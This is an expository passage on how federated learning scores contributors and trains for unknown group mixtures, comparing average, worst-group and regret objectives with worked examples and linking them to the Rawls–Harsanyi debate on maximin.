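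If one clinic's patients are all 30 years old and another's are all 70, an equal mixture contains both ages. The usual barycentre, which minimises the squared distances to the two groups, consists entirely of 50-year-olds, whom neither clinic treats. Such averaging may be acceptable for blurred and sharp versions of the same picture, but it gives a poor reference for groups with separate needs.

Li and colleagues' definition uses plain distances instead of squared ones, which makes a majority decisive. If two clinics have patients aged 30 and one has patients aged 70, the squared version gives an age of about 43. The plain version gives 30, because each year above 30 adds two years to the total distance from the first two clinics and removes only one from the distance to the third. The third clinic then has no influence on the standard the server judges it by. Li and colleagues also assume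 that all clients are benign, so the method has no defence against a majority of saboteurs.

### Contributors as judges

Some tasks, such as writing a summary, have no list of correct answers. For these, *FedEval-LLM* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses the participants' models to build the evaluation set and judge answers. Each participant trains a language model on its private data. Two of these models answer the same question, and other participants' models judge which answer is better. The system discards verdicts that change when the answers appear in the opposite order, then drops questions on which too few models gave a usable verdict or too few agreed. Each participant trains a referee on the remaining verdicts, and a panel of these referees decides by majority vote.

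With eight clients and a small model, panels of five referees matched human judgments on 58% of comparisons for general instructions and 50% for summaries, with verdicts that depended on the order of the answers counted as failures. A single referee trained on the same verdicts, but without a client's private data, matched them on 37% and 23%. Using several referees familiar with the task clearly improved agreement with human judgments.

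The reference is now whatever the participants' models agree on. He et al. acknowledge that the shared evaluation data mostly reflects common preferences and neglects individual perspectives, so they give each client its own referee. However, filtering for agreement tends to remove the questions on which groups differ, and the vote then favours the larger group. If two of eight clients hold group B's view and the server draws three referees at random, B has a majority on only 6 of the 56 possible panels.

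*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) has contributors score one another for a different reason. Secure aggregation protects privacy by hiding individual updates from the server, so only the client itself can work out how the model would perform without its update, and a selfish client can misreport the result. The paper's Everybody-Else score for client i therefore uses only the other clients' reports. Each other client j reports how much the full model improves on a model with only j's update, and how much the model without j's update improves on the starting model. Client i is the only client whose update contributes to all of these improvements, so their average mainly reflects i's contribution.

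With nine clients, the rankings correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 with a standard approximation of the Shapley value, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out. However, the method can give credit to a client who contributes nothing. In an example from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, client A adds nothing to any coalition, B always adds 1 and C always adds 2. Their Shapley values are 0, 1 and 2, but their Everybody-Else scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Clients can also lower one another's scores by reporting false numbers. In a test with six clients, a single client's report accounted for up to 31% of another's score.

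The reference hasn't changed, because everyone measures performance on one shared test set. With two contributors, the Everybody-Else formula equals the Shapley value, so group B still scores −0.226 if the test set comes from A. If each contributor tested on its own data, the reference would vary, but someone would still have to choose weights to combine the results.

Peer prediction needs no test set. It pays people for answers that help predict what others say, and aims to make honesty the most profitable strategy when nobody knows the truth. One version pays two raters according to how often their answers match on the same question, minus how often they match on different questions. Suppose "yes" is correct for half of the questions and each honest rater is right 90% of the time. Two honest raters match on 82% of shared questions and 50% of different ones, so they score 0.32. Two people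 who always click "yes" match every time on both, so they score 0, as do two people who click at random.

Now suppose that half of the questions ask whether the doctor should tell the patient, and the other half ask whether the doctor should leave it to the family. Raters from A say "yes" to 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Raters from B say "yes" to 20% of the first kind and 80% of the second.

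| Pair of raters | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 82% | 50% | +0.32 |
| Both from B | 68% | 50% | +0.18 |
| One from A and one from B | 26% | 50% | −0.24 |
| Either group with a random clicker | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If three quarters of the raters come from A and the system pairs people at random, honest raters from B score −0.135 on average, which is worse than clicking at random. They could score +0.18 by answering as a typical member of A would, so the scheme rewards the minority for hiding its opinion. Pairing people within their own group would fix this, but a saboteur could join the smaller group by claiming to belong to it.

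Xu and colleagues describe a peer-prediction scheme for buying data, which compares each vendor's data with the pooled data of all the others. They assume in their analysis that every vendor samples from the same true distribution, which excludes groups like A and B. They also cite results showing that no mechanism can guarantee honesty without a known truth if vendors may have outside information about one another, for example because they agreed beforehand on what to report.

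### Counting classes equally, or preparing for the worst reference

A server can also give up on a representative sample and ask what each client's model has learned about each class. The method in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* does this without any real images. For every client and every class, the server starts with random noise and adjusts it until the client's model responds to it as strongly as possible as a member of that class. A strong response suggests that the client trained on many examples of the class. After subtracting a baseline taken from the shared model, the server calculates each client's share of the total response for each class, and averages these shares over all classes:

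c_i = (1/K) Σ_c [ q_ic / Σ_j q_jc ]

Here K is the number of classes and q_ic is client i's response for class c. The reference is now a list of equally weighted classes, so a class held by only one client counts as much as one held by all of them.

The class-by-class method protected rare data in tests with five clients. When the only good source of a class was one or a few Mavericks, the final model recognised rare classes with 90.8% accuracy on clothing images and 61.2% on CIFAR-10. FedAvg with equal client weights reached 81.8% and 40.0%, and a method that weights clients by their similarity to the average update got 0% on both. Another test included a free-rider, who contributes almost nothing useful, alongside a Maverick. On CIFAR-10, the similarity method scored an honest client above the free-rider in only about 8% of comparisons, while the class-by-class method did so in practically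 all of them.

Its main weakness is that it measures how strongly a model responds, and an overconfident model responds strongly without knowing more. The researchers warn about this and do not attempt to handle saboteurs. Because the server uses no real pictures, a client who consistently labels cats as dogs could also get credit for dogs. The method also assumes that everyone accepts the same list of classes. It can stop common diseases from crowding out a rare one, but it can't decide whether "yes" or "no" is the better answer to a question about a prognosis.

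Distributionally robust valuation keeps the usual scoring rule but replaces the single reference with a set of allowed ones. A coalition's utility is its lowest utility under any reference in the set. If the set contains A's data, B's data and all mixtures of the two, the worst case is always one of the two unmixed references. A's ratings alone then have a utility of −0.40, B's alone −0.33, and both together −0.0325. The Shapley values are −0.051 for A and +0.019 for B. Neither group gets the heavy penalty it would under the other's reference, because their combined data produces a compromise with a much higher worst-case utility than either group's data alone.

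B's small advantage comes from the untrained model's output of 0.5. Had it started at 0.55, both groups would have scored 0. Choosing which test sets to admit is a more serious problem. Too narrow a selection leaves out a real group, while too broad a selection can let a bad test set determine the worst case. Suppose a saboteur gets the evaluator to admit a third test set in which every answer is "no". With the same training data, A's score falls to −0.141 and B's rises to +0.089. To keep such a test set out, the evaluator has to distinguish a saboteur from an honest minority before scoring anyone.

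## Training for an unknown mix of groups: agnostic and minimax objectives

A developer can also prepare for the worst reference during training. Mohri and colleagues proposed the agnostic objective for this purpose, as an alternative to weighting groups by how much data they supply. The developer leaves the mixture weights λ open and looks for a model that does tolerably well whatever they turn out to be.

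The agnostic loss of a model h is its loss on the worst mixture in a set Λ, which contains the mixtures the developer wants to be ready for:

L_Λ(h) = max_(λ ∈ Λ) L_D_λ(h)

The agnostic model is the one with the lowest agnostic loss. If Λ contains every possible mixture (the full simplex), the agnostic loss is the loss of the worst-served group, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses. That average can't exceed the largest group loss, and it equals the largest loss when all the weight is on the worst-served group. The model that pools groups A and B equally has a loss of 0.21 in A and 0.28 in B, so its agnostic loss is 0.28.

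### A gap that more data does not close

Pooling can be worse than the agnostic solution even with unlimited data. Mohri and colleagues prove this with two groups who answer a single question with 0 or 1. Everyone in the first group answers 1, and the second group splits evenly. The model gives each answer a probability, and its loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer.

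If both groups supply the same amount of data, a quarter of the pooled answers are 0. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so the pooled model gives answer 0 a probability of 1/4. Its loss is log(4/3) in the first group and ½ log 4 + ½ log(4/3) = log(4/√3) in the second.

As the probability of answer 0 rises to 1/2, the second group's loss falls and the first group's loss rises. At 1/2 both losses are log 2, and above 1/2 both rise, so log 2 is the lowest worst-case loss any model can reach.

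| Model | Probability of answer 0 | Loss in the unanimous group | Loss in the split group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1/4 | log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 | log(4/√3) ≈ 0.84 |
| Agnostic | 1/2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The gap in worst-case loss is log(2/√3), or about 0.14. Collecting more data can't close it, because the pooled model already matches the pooled distribution exactly, and that distribution is the wrong target for the split group.

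The agnostic model raises the unanimous group's loss by 0.41 and lowers the split group's by 0.14, so the average over both groups rises from 0.56 to 0.69. A developer would get the same model by training on the split group alone. People who click at random also produce an even split, so if the split group were random clickers, they would determine the model completely. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss it could have had, as regret does, would lead to a different model.

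### A game between the model and the weights

Mohri and colleagues describe training as a game between a learner, who picks the model, and an adversary, who picks the group weights λ. At each step the algorithm adjusts the model to lower its loss under the current weights. It also raises each group's weight in proportion to that group's loss, then moves the weights to the nearest point in Λ so that they still sum to one. After T steps it returns the average of the models from all the steps. If the loss is convex, the gap between this model's worst-case loss and the lowest possible worst-case loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

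Later versions often multiply the weights instead of adding to them. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, use the rule

λ_k ← λ_k e^(γL_k) / Σ_j λ_j e^(γL_j)

where L_k is group k's current loss and γ sets the speed. Take groups A and B with equal weights, γ = 1, and a model that the developer retrains fully in each round. The first model outputs 0.55, with losses of 0.2125 and 0.2825. B's weight therefore rises to 0.517, and the next model outputs 0.538. B still has the higher loss, so its weight rises again. After ten updates it is 0.567 and the model outputs 0.503. The changes get smaller as the two losses approach each other, and they stop when the losses are equal.

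In Ro and colleagues' version, the server sends the phones the model and the current weights, and each phone sends back its updated model and its loss on each kind of data. Secure aggregation gives the server each group's total loss without revealing which phone belongs to which group.

Researchers who hold all the data in one place usually call the same objective group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, and cite a 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains that each training example needs a group label but the finished model isn't given one. Researchers have used group DRO to reduce differences between patient groups in health care and to protect the worst-served users of recommendation systems, according to *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax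 problems* (2026). The word "agnostic" has another meaning in *FedeRage* (2026), where it refers to training when the server lacks information about how often each client will be available.

### What the early experiments found

Mohri and colleagues tested the method on census records. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the two groups were people with a doctorate and everyone else. The same researchers also trained a model to predict the next word in a mixture of documents and film dialogue. Ro and colleagues used posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, then ran a live experiment on a Spanish phone keyboard with about 1.5 million devices. The word-prediction results are in perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, where lower is better.

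| Task | Group | Pooled | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, accuracy (Mohri and colleagues) | Doctorate | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| | No doctorate | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Mixed text, perplexity (Mohri and colleagues) | Documents | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| | Film dialogue | 62.5 | 78.5 |
| Stack Overflow, perplexity (Ro and colleagues) | Answers | 53.1 | 51.9 |
| | Questions | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Spanish keyboard, perplexity (Ro and colleagues) | Argentina | 56.0 | 53.4 |
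| | Several Latin American countries | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| | United States | 44.2 | 52.2 |

The group that did worst under pooling improved every time, while every other group in the table got worse, by amounts that varied a lot. On Stack Overflow, the higher of the two perplexities fell by only 0.4, from 53.1 to 52.7, while the perplexity for questions rose by 9.3. Including questions in the training data did help the model on answers, where the agnostic model had a perplexity of 51.9, compared with 52.9 for a model trained on answers alone.

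The keyboard experiment failed by its own objective, because the highest perplexity of any group rose from 56.0 with the pooled model to 60.6 with the agnostic model. Ro and colleagues count the result as a success because Argentina improved and the other groups worsened slightly less than they did when the model trained on Argentina alone. The algorithm should have shifted weight to the Latin American group once that group's loss overtook Argentina's. Ro and colleagues don't explain why the final model shows no sign of this, and they report no repeated runs of the keyboard experiment.

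Training for the worst-performing group doesn't always lower average accuracy. With three kinds of clothing as the groups, Mohri and colleagues' method raised accuracy on shirts, the hardest kind, from 71.2% to 74.5%, and overall accuracy from 81.8% to 82.3%. But accuracy on shirts varied by six to eight points between runs.

Mohri and colleagues also suggest the objective as a definition of fairness, which they call good-intent fairness. The groups then differ in a protected characteristic such as sex or race, and the developer minimises the highest group loss. They say this corrects only bias from the training procedure, such as fitting the model mostly to one group's data. The objective treats each group's own data as correct for that group, so if employers have underpaid women, a model that accurately predicts women's salaries will predict low ones and still have a low loss for women.

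### How much data and communication it takes

A worst-case guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of each group's loss. In Mohri and colleagues' analysis, the uncertainty about the loss on a mixture depends on

Σ λ_k² / m_k

where m_k is the number of examples from group k. If the weights match the sample proportions, this equals one divided by the total number of examples. If all the weight is on one group, it is one divided by that group's number. The income data has 32,561 people but only 413 with doctorates, so a guarantee that covers every mixture is roughly as weak as one based on 413 people. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for group DRO, with the rarest groups setting the limit.

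Mohri and colleagues deal with this by penalising weights that are far from the sample proportions. The penalty makes the estimates more reliable, but it moves the model back towards the pooled one, which reduces the protection for small groups. Another remedy is to use fewer, larger groups. A single phone typically has only a few hundred examples, so Ro and colleagues pooled phones by country or region.

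A developer can do better by choosing which groups to collect more data from. Theorists study this as multi-distribution learning, and *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) summarises their results. To get within ε of the best possible worst-group error over k groups, a learner needs about (d + k)/ε² examples in total, ignoring logarithms, where d measures how flexible the class of models is. With d = 1,000 and 100 groups, that is about 1,100/ε² examples, a tenth more than a single group needs. Training a separate model to the same precision for each group would take about 100,000/ε².

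Hanashiro and colleagues show that this advantage can disappear in a case that looks easier, where every group has the same best classifier and the labels contain a moderate amount of random noise. Learning a single group then takes only about d/ε examples. With k groups, the learner also has to check that its error is close to the minimum in each group, which takes about 1/ε² examples per group, or 10,000 for a precision of one percentage point. For simple models, training on each group separately is no worse.

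A developer who chooses which examples to have labelled will save little money when groups disagree about the answer itself, as A and B do. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang, 2025) shows that a learner that must output a model from the chosen class needs at least about kν/ε² labels, where ν is the best achievable worst-group error. Such disagreement makes ν large even for the best shared model.

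In federated learning, the number of rounds of communication can matter more than the number of examples. Ro and colleagues estimated that a direct implementation of the original algorithm would need a few hundred thousand rounds, while their own version used 3,000 for the keyboard. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the number of rounds for neural networks that grows with (log m)², where m is the number of contributors. Earlier bounds grew with m² or faster. Going from 10 contributors to 1,000 multiplies (log m)² by 9 and m² by 10,000.

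Their algorithm uses the multiplicative rule but makes the weights equal again at regular intervals, because a group whose weight has fallen almost to zero could otherwise take a very long time to recover. In handwriting tests that treated each writer as a group, it needed about as many rounds as the better of two older methods for 20 or 50 writers, and fewer than either for 100 or more.

Much faster methods exist for some minimax problems. *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (Sun and Wei, 2022) presents a method whose number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). But the proof requires the objective to curve downwards in the adversary's variable, and the agnostic objective is linear in λ. A penalty on λ like the one Mohri and colleagues use would add the curvature, though it would also change the objective.

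Small samples add another uncertainty, because they may misrepresent the groups they come from. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, guard against both this and an unknown mixture. They let each client's distribution lie anywhere within a set Wasserstein distance of its sample, and train for the worst combination of distributions and weights. Clients make several updates between contacts with the server, and the gap to the optimum shrinks as T^(−3/8) over T updates.

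Liu and colleagues tested the method by simulating demand in six markets. Emerging markets supplied 60% of the training data and volatile late-stage markets 2.5%, and the researchers reversed these shares when the model went into use. The average squared error was 0.0352 for FedAvg, 0.0148 for the original agnostic method and 0.0136 for the new one. Most of the improvement over FedAvg came from preparing for other mixtures, which the original method already did. When the mixture in use matched the training mixture, FedAvg did best, so a developer who knows the mixture and cares only about average performance would do better without agnostic training.

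### The mixture behind the minimax model

Leaving λ open doesn't do away with the reference. Suppose the loss is convex, so that blending two models never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses, and that Λ contains every blend of its members. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Mohri and colleagues use in their convergence proof, then gives

min_h max_λ L_D_λ(h) = max_λ min_h L_D_λ(h)

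On the left, the developer chooses a model and then faces the worst mixture for it, while on the right the mixture is fixed first and the developer trains the best model for it. Let λ*, the least favourable mixture, be the mixture that achieves the maximum on the right. The agnostic model's loss on λ* can't exceed its worst-case loss, which by the equation equals the lowest loss any model can reach on λ*, so the agnostic model is optimal for λ*. If only one model is optimal for λ*, a developer who had picked λ* as the reference and trained in the ordinary way would have obtained the same model.

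Let λ be the weight on group A in a mix of groups A and B. The share of people who endorse the frank answer is then q = 0.2 + 0.7λ. The best model outputs p = q, which leaves a loss of q(1 − q).

| Weight on A | Best p | Loss of the best model on that mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.160 |
| 3/7 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.248 |
| 3/4 | 0.725 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

The loss is highest when opinion is evenly divided, which happens with a mix of 3/7 A and 4/7 B. The agnostic model outputs 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25 in both groups. Compared with equal pooling, B's loss falls from 0.28 to 0.25 and A's rises from 0.21 to 0.25. The untrained model also happened to output 0.5, so training on the ratings doesn't change its output.

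B gets the larger weight because its opinions are closer to an even split. Its share of endorsers is 30 points below one half and A's is 40 points above, so it takes more of B to balance A. The weights don't depend on the number of people in each group or on any judgement about whose view deserves more attention.

Mohri and colleagues describe λ* as a kind of centre of Λ, which might suggest that it would make a neutral standard for scoring contributors. With λ* as the validation mixture and the models trained by pooling as before, the Shapley values are

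φ_A = (3/7)(0.26375) − (4/7)(0.26125) ≈ −0.036

φ_B = −(3/7)(0.22625) + (4/7)(0.22875) ≈ +0.034

A would appear to have harmed the model and B to have helped it. These figures differ from the earlier distributionally robust scores of −0.051 and +0.019 because that method picks the worst reference separately for each coalition. An evaluator who used either set of scores to remove contributors would remove A, even though A's ratings are as honest as B's.

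The loss isn't convex for neural networks, so the agnostic model may not be optimal for any mixture. Bai and colleagues guarantee only that their algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the model no longer help much. The agnostic loss also depends on Λ, the groups and the loss function, all of which people have to choose.

### Choosing the groups, the allowed mixtures and the loss

The choice of groups determines which populations the guarantee covers. If the groups are the two kinds of phone in Mohri and colleagues' example, their mixtures contain between 5% and 70% technical users. The users of a new device that sells only to engineers would fall outside that range. If the groups are technical and other users, the guarantee covers every share from 0% to 100%, but the developer needs to know which users are technical.

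Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping clients by similarity of their data, by native language, or by the app people type in. Ro and colleagues grouped the Spanish keyboard's users by locale. Grouping them by app would not have specifically protected users in Argentina, because every app's data would have mixed the countries.

A group missing from the list has no guarantee of its own. Suppose the developer lists A and a group C in which 60% endorse the frank answer, and leaves out B. The least favourable mixture is C alone, because its opinions are closest to an even split, so the model outputs 0.6. The loss is 0.18 in A and 0.24 in C, as the developer intended, but 0.32 in B, which is higher than under equal pooling of A and B. Mohri and colleagues give a bound for populations outside the list, but it includes a term that grows with the distance to the nearest allowed mixture, so it can be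 too loose to be useful for a group that answers very differently. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) defines group DRO over a "given collection of groups", and the optimisation does not check that collection.

Developers can also narrow Λ when they know something about their users. If A makes up between 60% and 80% of them, the worst allowed mixture is the one with 60%, and the model outputs 0.62. A's loss is then 0.17 and B's is 0.34. This is sensible if the goal is to do well for the user population as a whole, but B, the minority in every allowed mixture, does much worse than with the full simplex. Mohri and colleagues mention a softer version, in which the developer gives each mixture a prior probability and unlikely mixtures count for less.

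A model that knows which group it is serving does not need to compromise, and Mohri and colleagues allow for this. The model could output 0.2 for B, leaving a loss of 0.16 there. But the agnostic objective then hardly constrains its output for A. Any output from about 0.64 to 1 keeps A's loss at or below 0.16, so all are equally good by the worst-case standard, although 0.9 would serve A's raters best. The developer needs a further rule to choose among them.

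The choice of loss function can change which group counts as worst off. On the Spanish keyboard, Argentina had the highest perplexity under pooled training, so Ro and colleagues called it the harder group. But it also had the highest share of correctly predicted words, at 11.9%, compared with 10.5% for Spanish speakers in the United States. Agnostic training raised Argentina's share to 12.3% and lowered the US share to 9.6%, so by this measure it helped the best-off group and hurt the worst-off one.

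## Average, worst case or regret: how to compare losses between groups

On the Spanish keyboard, the group that counted as worst off depended on the measure of error. It can also change when the measure stays the same and the developer compares the groups differently. Write L_k(h) for group k's loss under model h. Developers can then minimise any of these:

- Average loss, Σ λ_k L_k(h), where λ_k is the weight on group k.
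- Worst-group loss, max_k L_k(h), which is the agnostic objective when every mixture is allowed.
- Worst-group regret, max_k [L_k(h) − L_k*], where L_k* is the lowest loss that any model could reach in group k alone.

As before, 90% of raters in group A and 20% in group B endorse the frank answer. The lowest possible loss in a group where a share q of raters endorse the answer is q(1 − q), so the regret of a model that outputs p is (p − q)².

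| What the developer minimises | p | Loss in A | Loss in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, groups weighted equally | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average loss, A weighted 3 to 1 | 0.725 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Worst-group regret | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The equal average and worst-group regret give the same output only because there are two groups, and the average of two numbers is their midpoint. Worst-group regret doesn't depend on group size, so its output stays at 0.55 however many raters group A has.

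### Why worst-group loss returns the untrained answer

An output of 0.5 is equally far from "yes" and "no", so every rater's squared error is 0.25, and so is every group's loss, whatever its members think. A higher output raises the loss in any group where fewer than half endorse the answer, and a lower output raises it in any group where more than half do. If there are groups of both kinds, minimising the worst group's loss therefore gives 0.5, the same output the untrained model started with.

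An output of 0.5 may be sensible when groups are far apart, but the objective also gives 0.5 when one group endorses the answer at 99% and the other at 49%. Cross-entropy has the same property, since an output of 0.5 gives every rater a loss of log 2. If every group's endorsement rate is on the same side of 0.5, the model's output matches the rate of the most evenly divided group, as it did when the developer listed A and C but left out B.

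### What regret subtracts

Disagreement within each group accounts for 0.16 of B's loss and 0.09 of A's. If we compare raw losses, we treat B's internal disagreement as if the model had caused it, and the output moves towards B to compensate. Regret subtracts the loss due to internal disagreement and leaves only the loss that a different model could have avoided.

Which group is worse off can depend on whether we measure loss or regret. In Mohri and colleagues' example of a unanimous group and an evenly split one, the split group has the higher loss under the pooled model, but the unanimous group has the higher regret, 0.29 against 0.14. Minimising the worst loss therefore raised the probability of answer 0 above the pooled model's 1/4, while minimising the worst regret would lower it to 1/5.

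Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove the general point with a choice between two estimates, 0.3 and 0.6. One group's value is always 0.1, and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Minimizing worst-group loss selects 0.6, while minimizing worst-group regret selects 0.3. The noisy group's loss is 0.26 at 0.6 and 0.29 at 0.3, so choosing 0.6 lowers its loss by 0.03 but raises the other group's by 0.21.

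They also give a case where regret seems to choose badly. With a small number filled in for one they leave general, the losses are:

| Model | Loss in group 1 | Loss in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.4 |

Z looks like the best compromise, and minimising worst-group loss selects it. Minimising worst-group regret selects Y instead, with a worst regret of 0.5 against Z's 0.51, because group 1 would have no loss under X. If the developer deletes X from the list, Z's worst regret falls to 0.01 and the regret rule selects Z. The regret rule's choice between Y and Z therefore depends on whether X is on the list, even though neither rule would choose X. Agarwal and Zhang note that such cases can arise in practice when the best models for different groups vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

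A developer who trains for regret must first estimate each group's lowest possible loss, usually by fitting a separate model to each group. Agarwal and Zhang then train the model against an adversary, as in the agnostic method, but their adversary picks the distribution with the highest regret. With n training examples, the result comes within about 1/√n of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, or within about 1/n for squared loss and a convex class of models. Training for worst-case loss cannot in general converge faster than 1/√n.

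*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) extends the aim to subgroups that could arise but are missing from the training data. It also notes that the objective is hard to optimise because it has a kink wherever two groups tie for the highest regret, as A and B do at 0.55.

### Where one group ends and another begins

Suppose nobody in one half of B endorses the frank answer, while 40% in the other half do. If the developer lists the halves as separate groups, the most extreme groups are at 0% and 90%, and the regret solution moves from 0.55 to 0.45 even though no rating has changed.

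| Groups on the list | Average, each group weighted equally | Worst-group loss | Worst-group regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| A and the two halves of B | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Every rater separately, A and B equally large | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Splitting B in half turns 0.04 of its internal disagreement of 0.16 into a difference between the halves. The other 0.12 remains inside them, so regret now subtracts only 0.12. If every rater is a separate group, regret equals loss, because a model could match any single rater perfectly and there is nothing to subtract. Of these rules, only an average that weights people equally never depends on how they are grouped.

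B has a reason to ask for the split, since 0.45 is closer than 0.55 to the opinions of both its halves. A could respond by listing its own firmest supporters separately. If half of A endorses the answer at 100% and half at 80%, the output moves back up to 0.5. Copying a group doesn't change the regret solution, although it did shift an equal mixture when a data owner split identical data among four companies. Only a subgroup with more extreme opinions can move the regret solution.

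Chance can produce such subgroups. If a developer divides B into groups of five raters, about a third of the groups will contain no endorsers, while 59% of five-rater groups from A will contain only endorsers. A developer can limit both problems by fixing the groups before anyone sees the ratings and requiring a minimum size. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that using too many subgroups can also make the model much worse overall.

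A large group's average can hide members who are served badly. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) notes that worst-group training protects the worst-off group but still averages losses within it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) gives the example of very badly served people who belong to a group with a good average. The developer then works on a different group, whose worst-served members may be much better off than they are.

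Groups can also overlap. The method in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) lets a developer list women, an ethnic minority and the women of that minority as three groups, and the finished model does not need data on who belongs to which. But ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 combinations, and most of them probably include too few people to measure reliably, so somebody has to decide which combinations matter. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) calls the choice of which groups to treat as underprivileged an important decision in itself.

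### The case for the worst-off and the case for the average

Researchers who train for the worst-off group often cite the philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains Rawls's argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. Principles for a society are fair if people would agree to them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it.
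2. People behind the veil can't reliably estimate their chances of ending up in each position, and they can never renegotiate.
3. They could live with the worst position under Rawls's principles and would care comparatively little about gaining more, whereas the worst position under the alternatives could be intolerable.
4. In such circumstances it is rational to follow the maximin rule and pick the option whose worst outcome is best.
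5. They would therefore choose guaranteed basic liberties, fair opportunities and a social minimum, and would allow inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged. The last condition is the difference principle.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, kept the veil of ignorance but rejected the maximin rule. In his view, a person makes a moral judgement by imagining an equal chance, 1/n, of being any of the n members of society. A rational person maximises expected utility, which here is Σ u_i/n, the average utility of all members. The equal chances also express the moral idea that everyone's interests start with the same weight.

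Harsanyi argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Anyone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash. The rule doesn't avoid probabilities either, since following it amounts to treating the worst outcome as nearly certain. He argues that the moral version, the difference principle, also gives absurd results. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to the patient with cancer.

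Minimising the worst regret would give it to the healthy patient, who has more to lose. Regret measures only how much better people could have done, not how badly off they are, so minimising the worst regret is not a version of Rawls's principle, even though both concern a worst case.

Defenders of Rawls can grant that maximin is usually a bad rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes sense when someone needs a guaranteed amount to stay alive and a gamble might leave them with less. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also separates the moral priority of the worst-off from the rule for uncertain choices, and gives reasons for that priority that do not depend on the rule. The Chicago example alone can't refute those reasons, though the antibiotic example might. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) concludes that decision theory cannot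 settle the disagreement because Rawls and Harsanyi start from different moral ideals. Philosophers still dispute what people behind the veil would choose. In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) defend the difference principle against a critic who argues that people behind the veil would reject it.

Prioritarians take a middle position. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that large enough benefits to others can outweigh it. A developer could apply this by squaring each group's loss before averaging, so that high losses count disproportionately. With three raters from A for every one from B, the output is then about 0.62, between the 0.725 that minimises average loss and the 0.5 that minimises the worst loss. Higher powers would bring it closer to 0.5, and a prioritarian has to justify the power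 they choose.

Giving priority to the worst-off group is different from making all groups equal. With groups at 90% and 70%, only an output of 0.5 equalises their losses, at 0.25 each. An output of 0.7 minimises the worst loss and leaves both groups better off, with losses of 0.13 and 0.21. *Minimax Group Fairness* states the general result that no group has a higher error under the minimax solution than under one that equalises errors.

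Maximin's defect is that it ignores everyone except the worst-off. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) reports that maximin left 83% of the entries in a 2021 search-engine competition tied. The usual fix, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. For a model that can identify which group it is serving, leximin would supply the further rule that the worst-case standard lacked, and select 0.9 for A. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls gave priority to the combined benefits of a least advantaged group that includes more people than the very worst-off, and did not intend leximin.

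### Prediction loss and primary goods

Rawls measured advantage in primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect, which people need whatever their plans in life. A high prediction loss may have little to do with these. In Mohri and colleagues' census experiment, pooled training gave the lowest accuracy for people with doctorates, so worst-group training prioritised them, though few people would call them the least advantaged members of society.

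*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* applies the difference principle to welfare instead. In its example, retraining a lending model for fairness increased approvals of Black applicants by 165%. Individual applicants were worse off, but Black applicants as a group received substantially more financing. On this reading, a less accurate model is justified if it leaves the disadvantaged group better off overall. The developer must then find out how predictions affect people's lives, which a validation set doesn't record.

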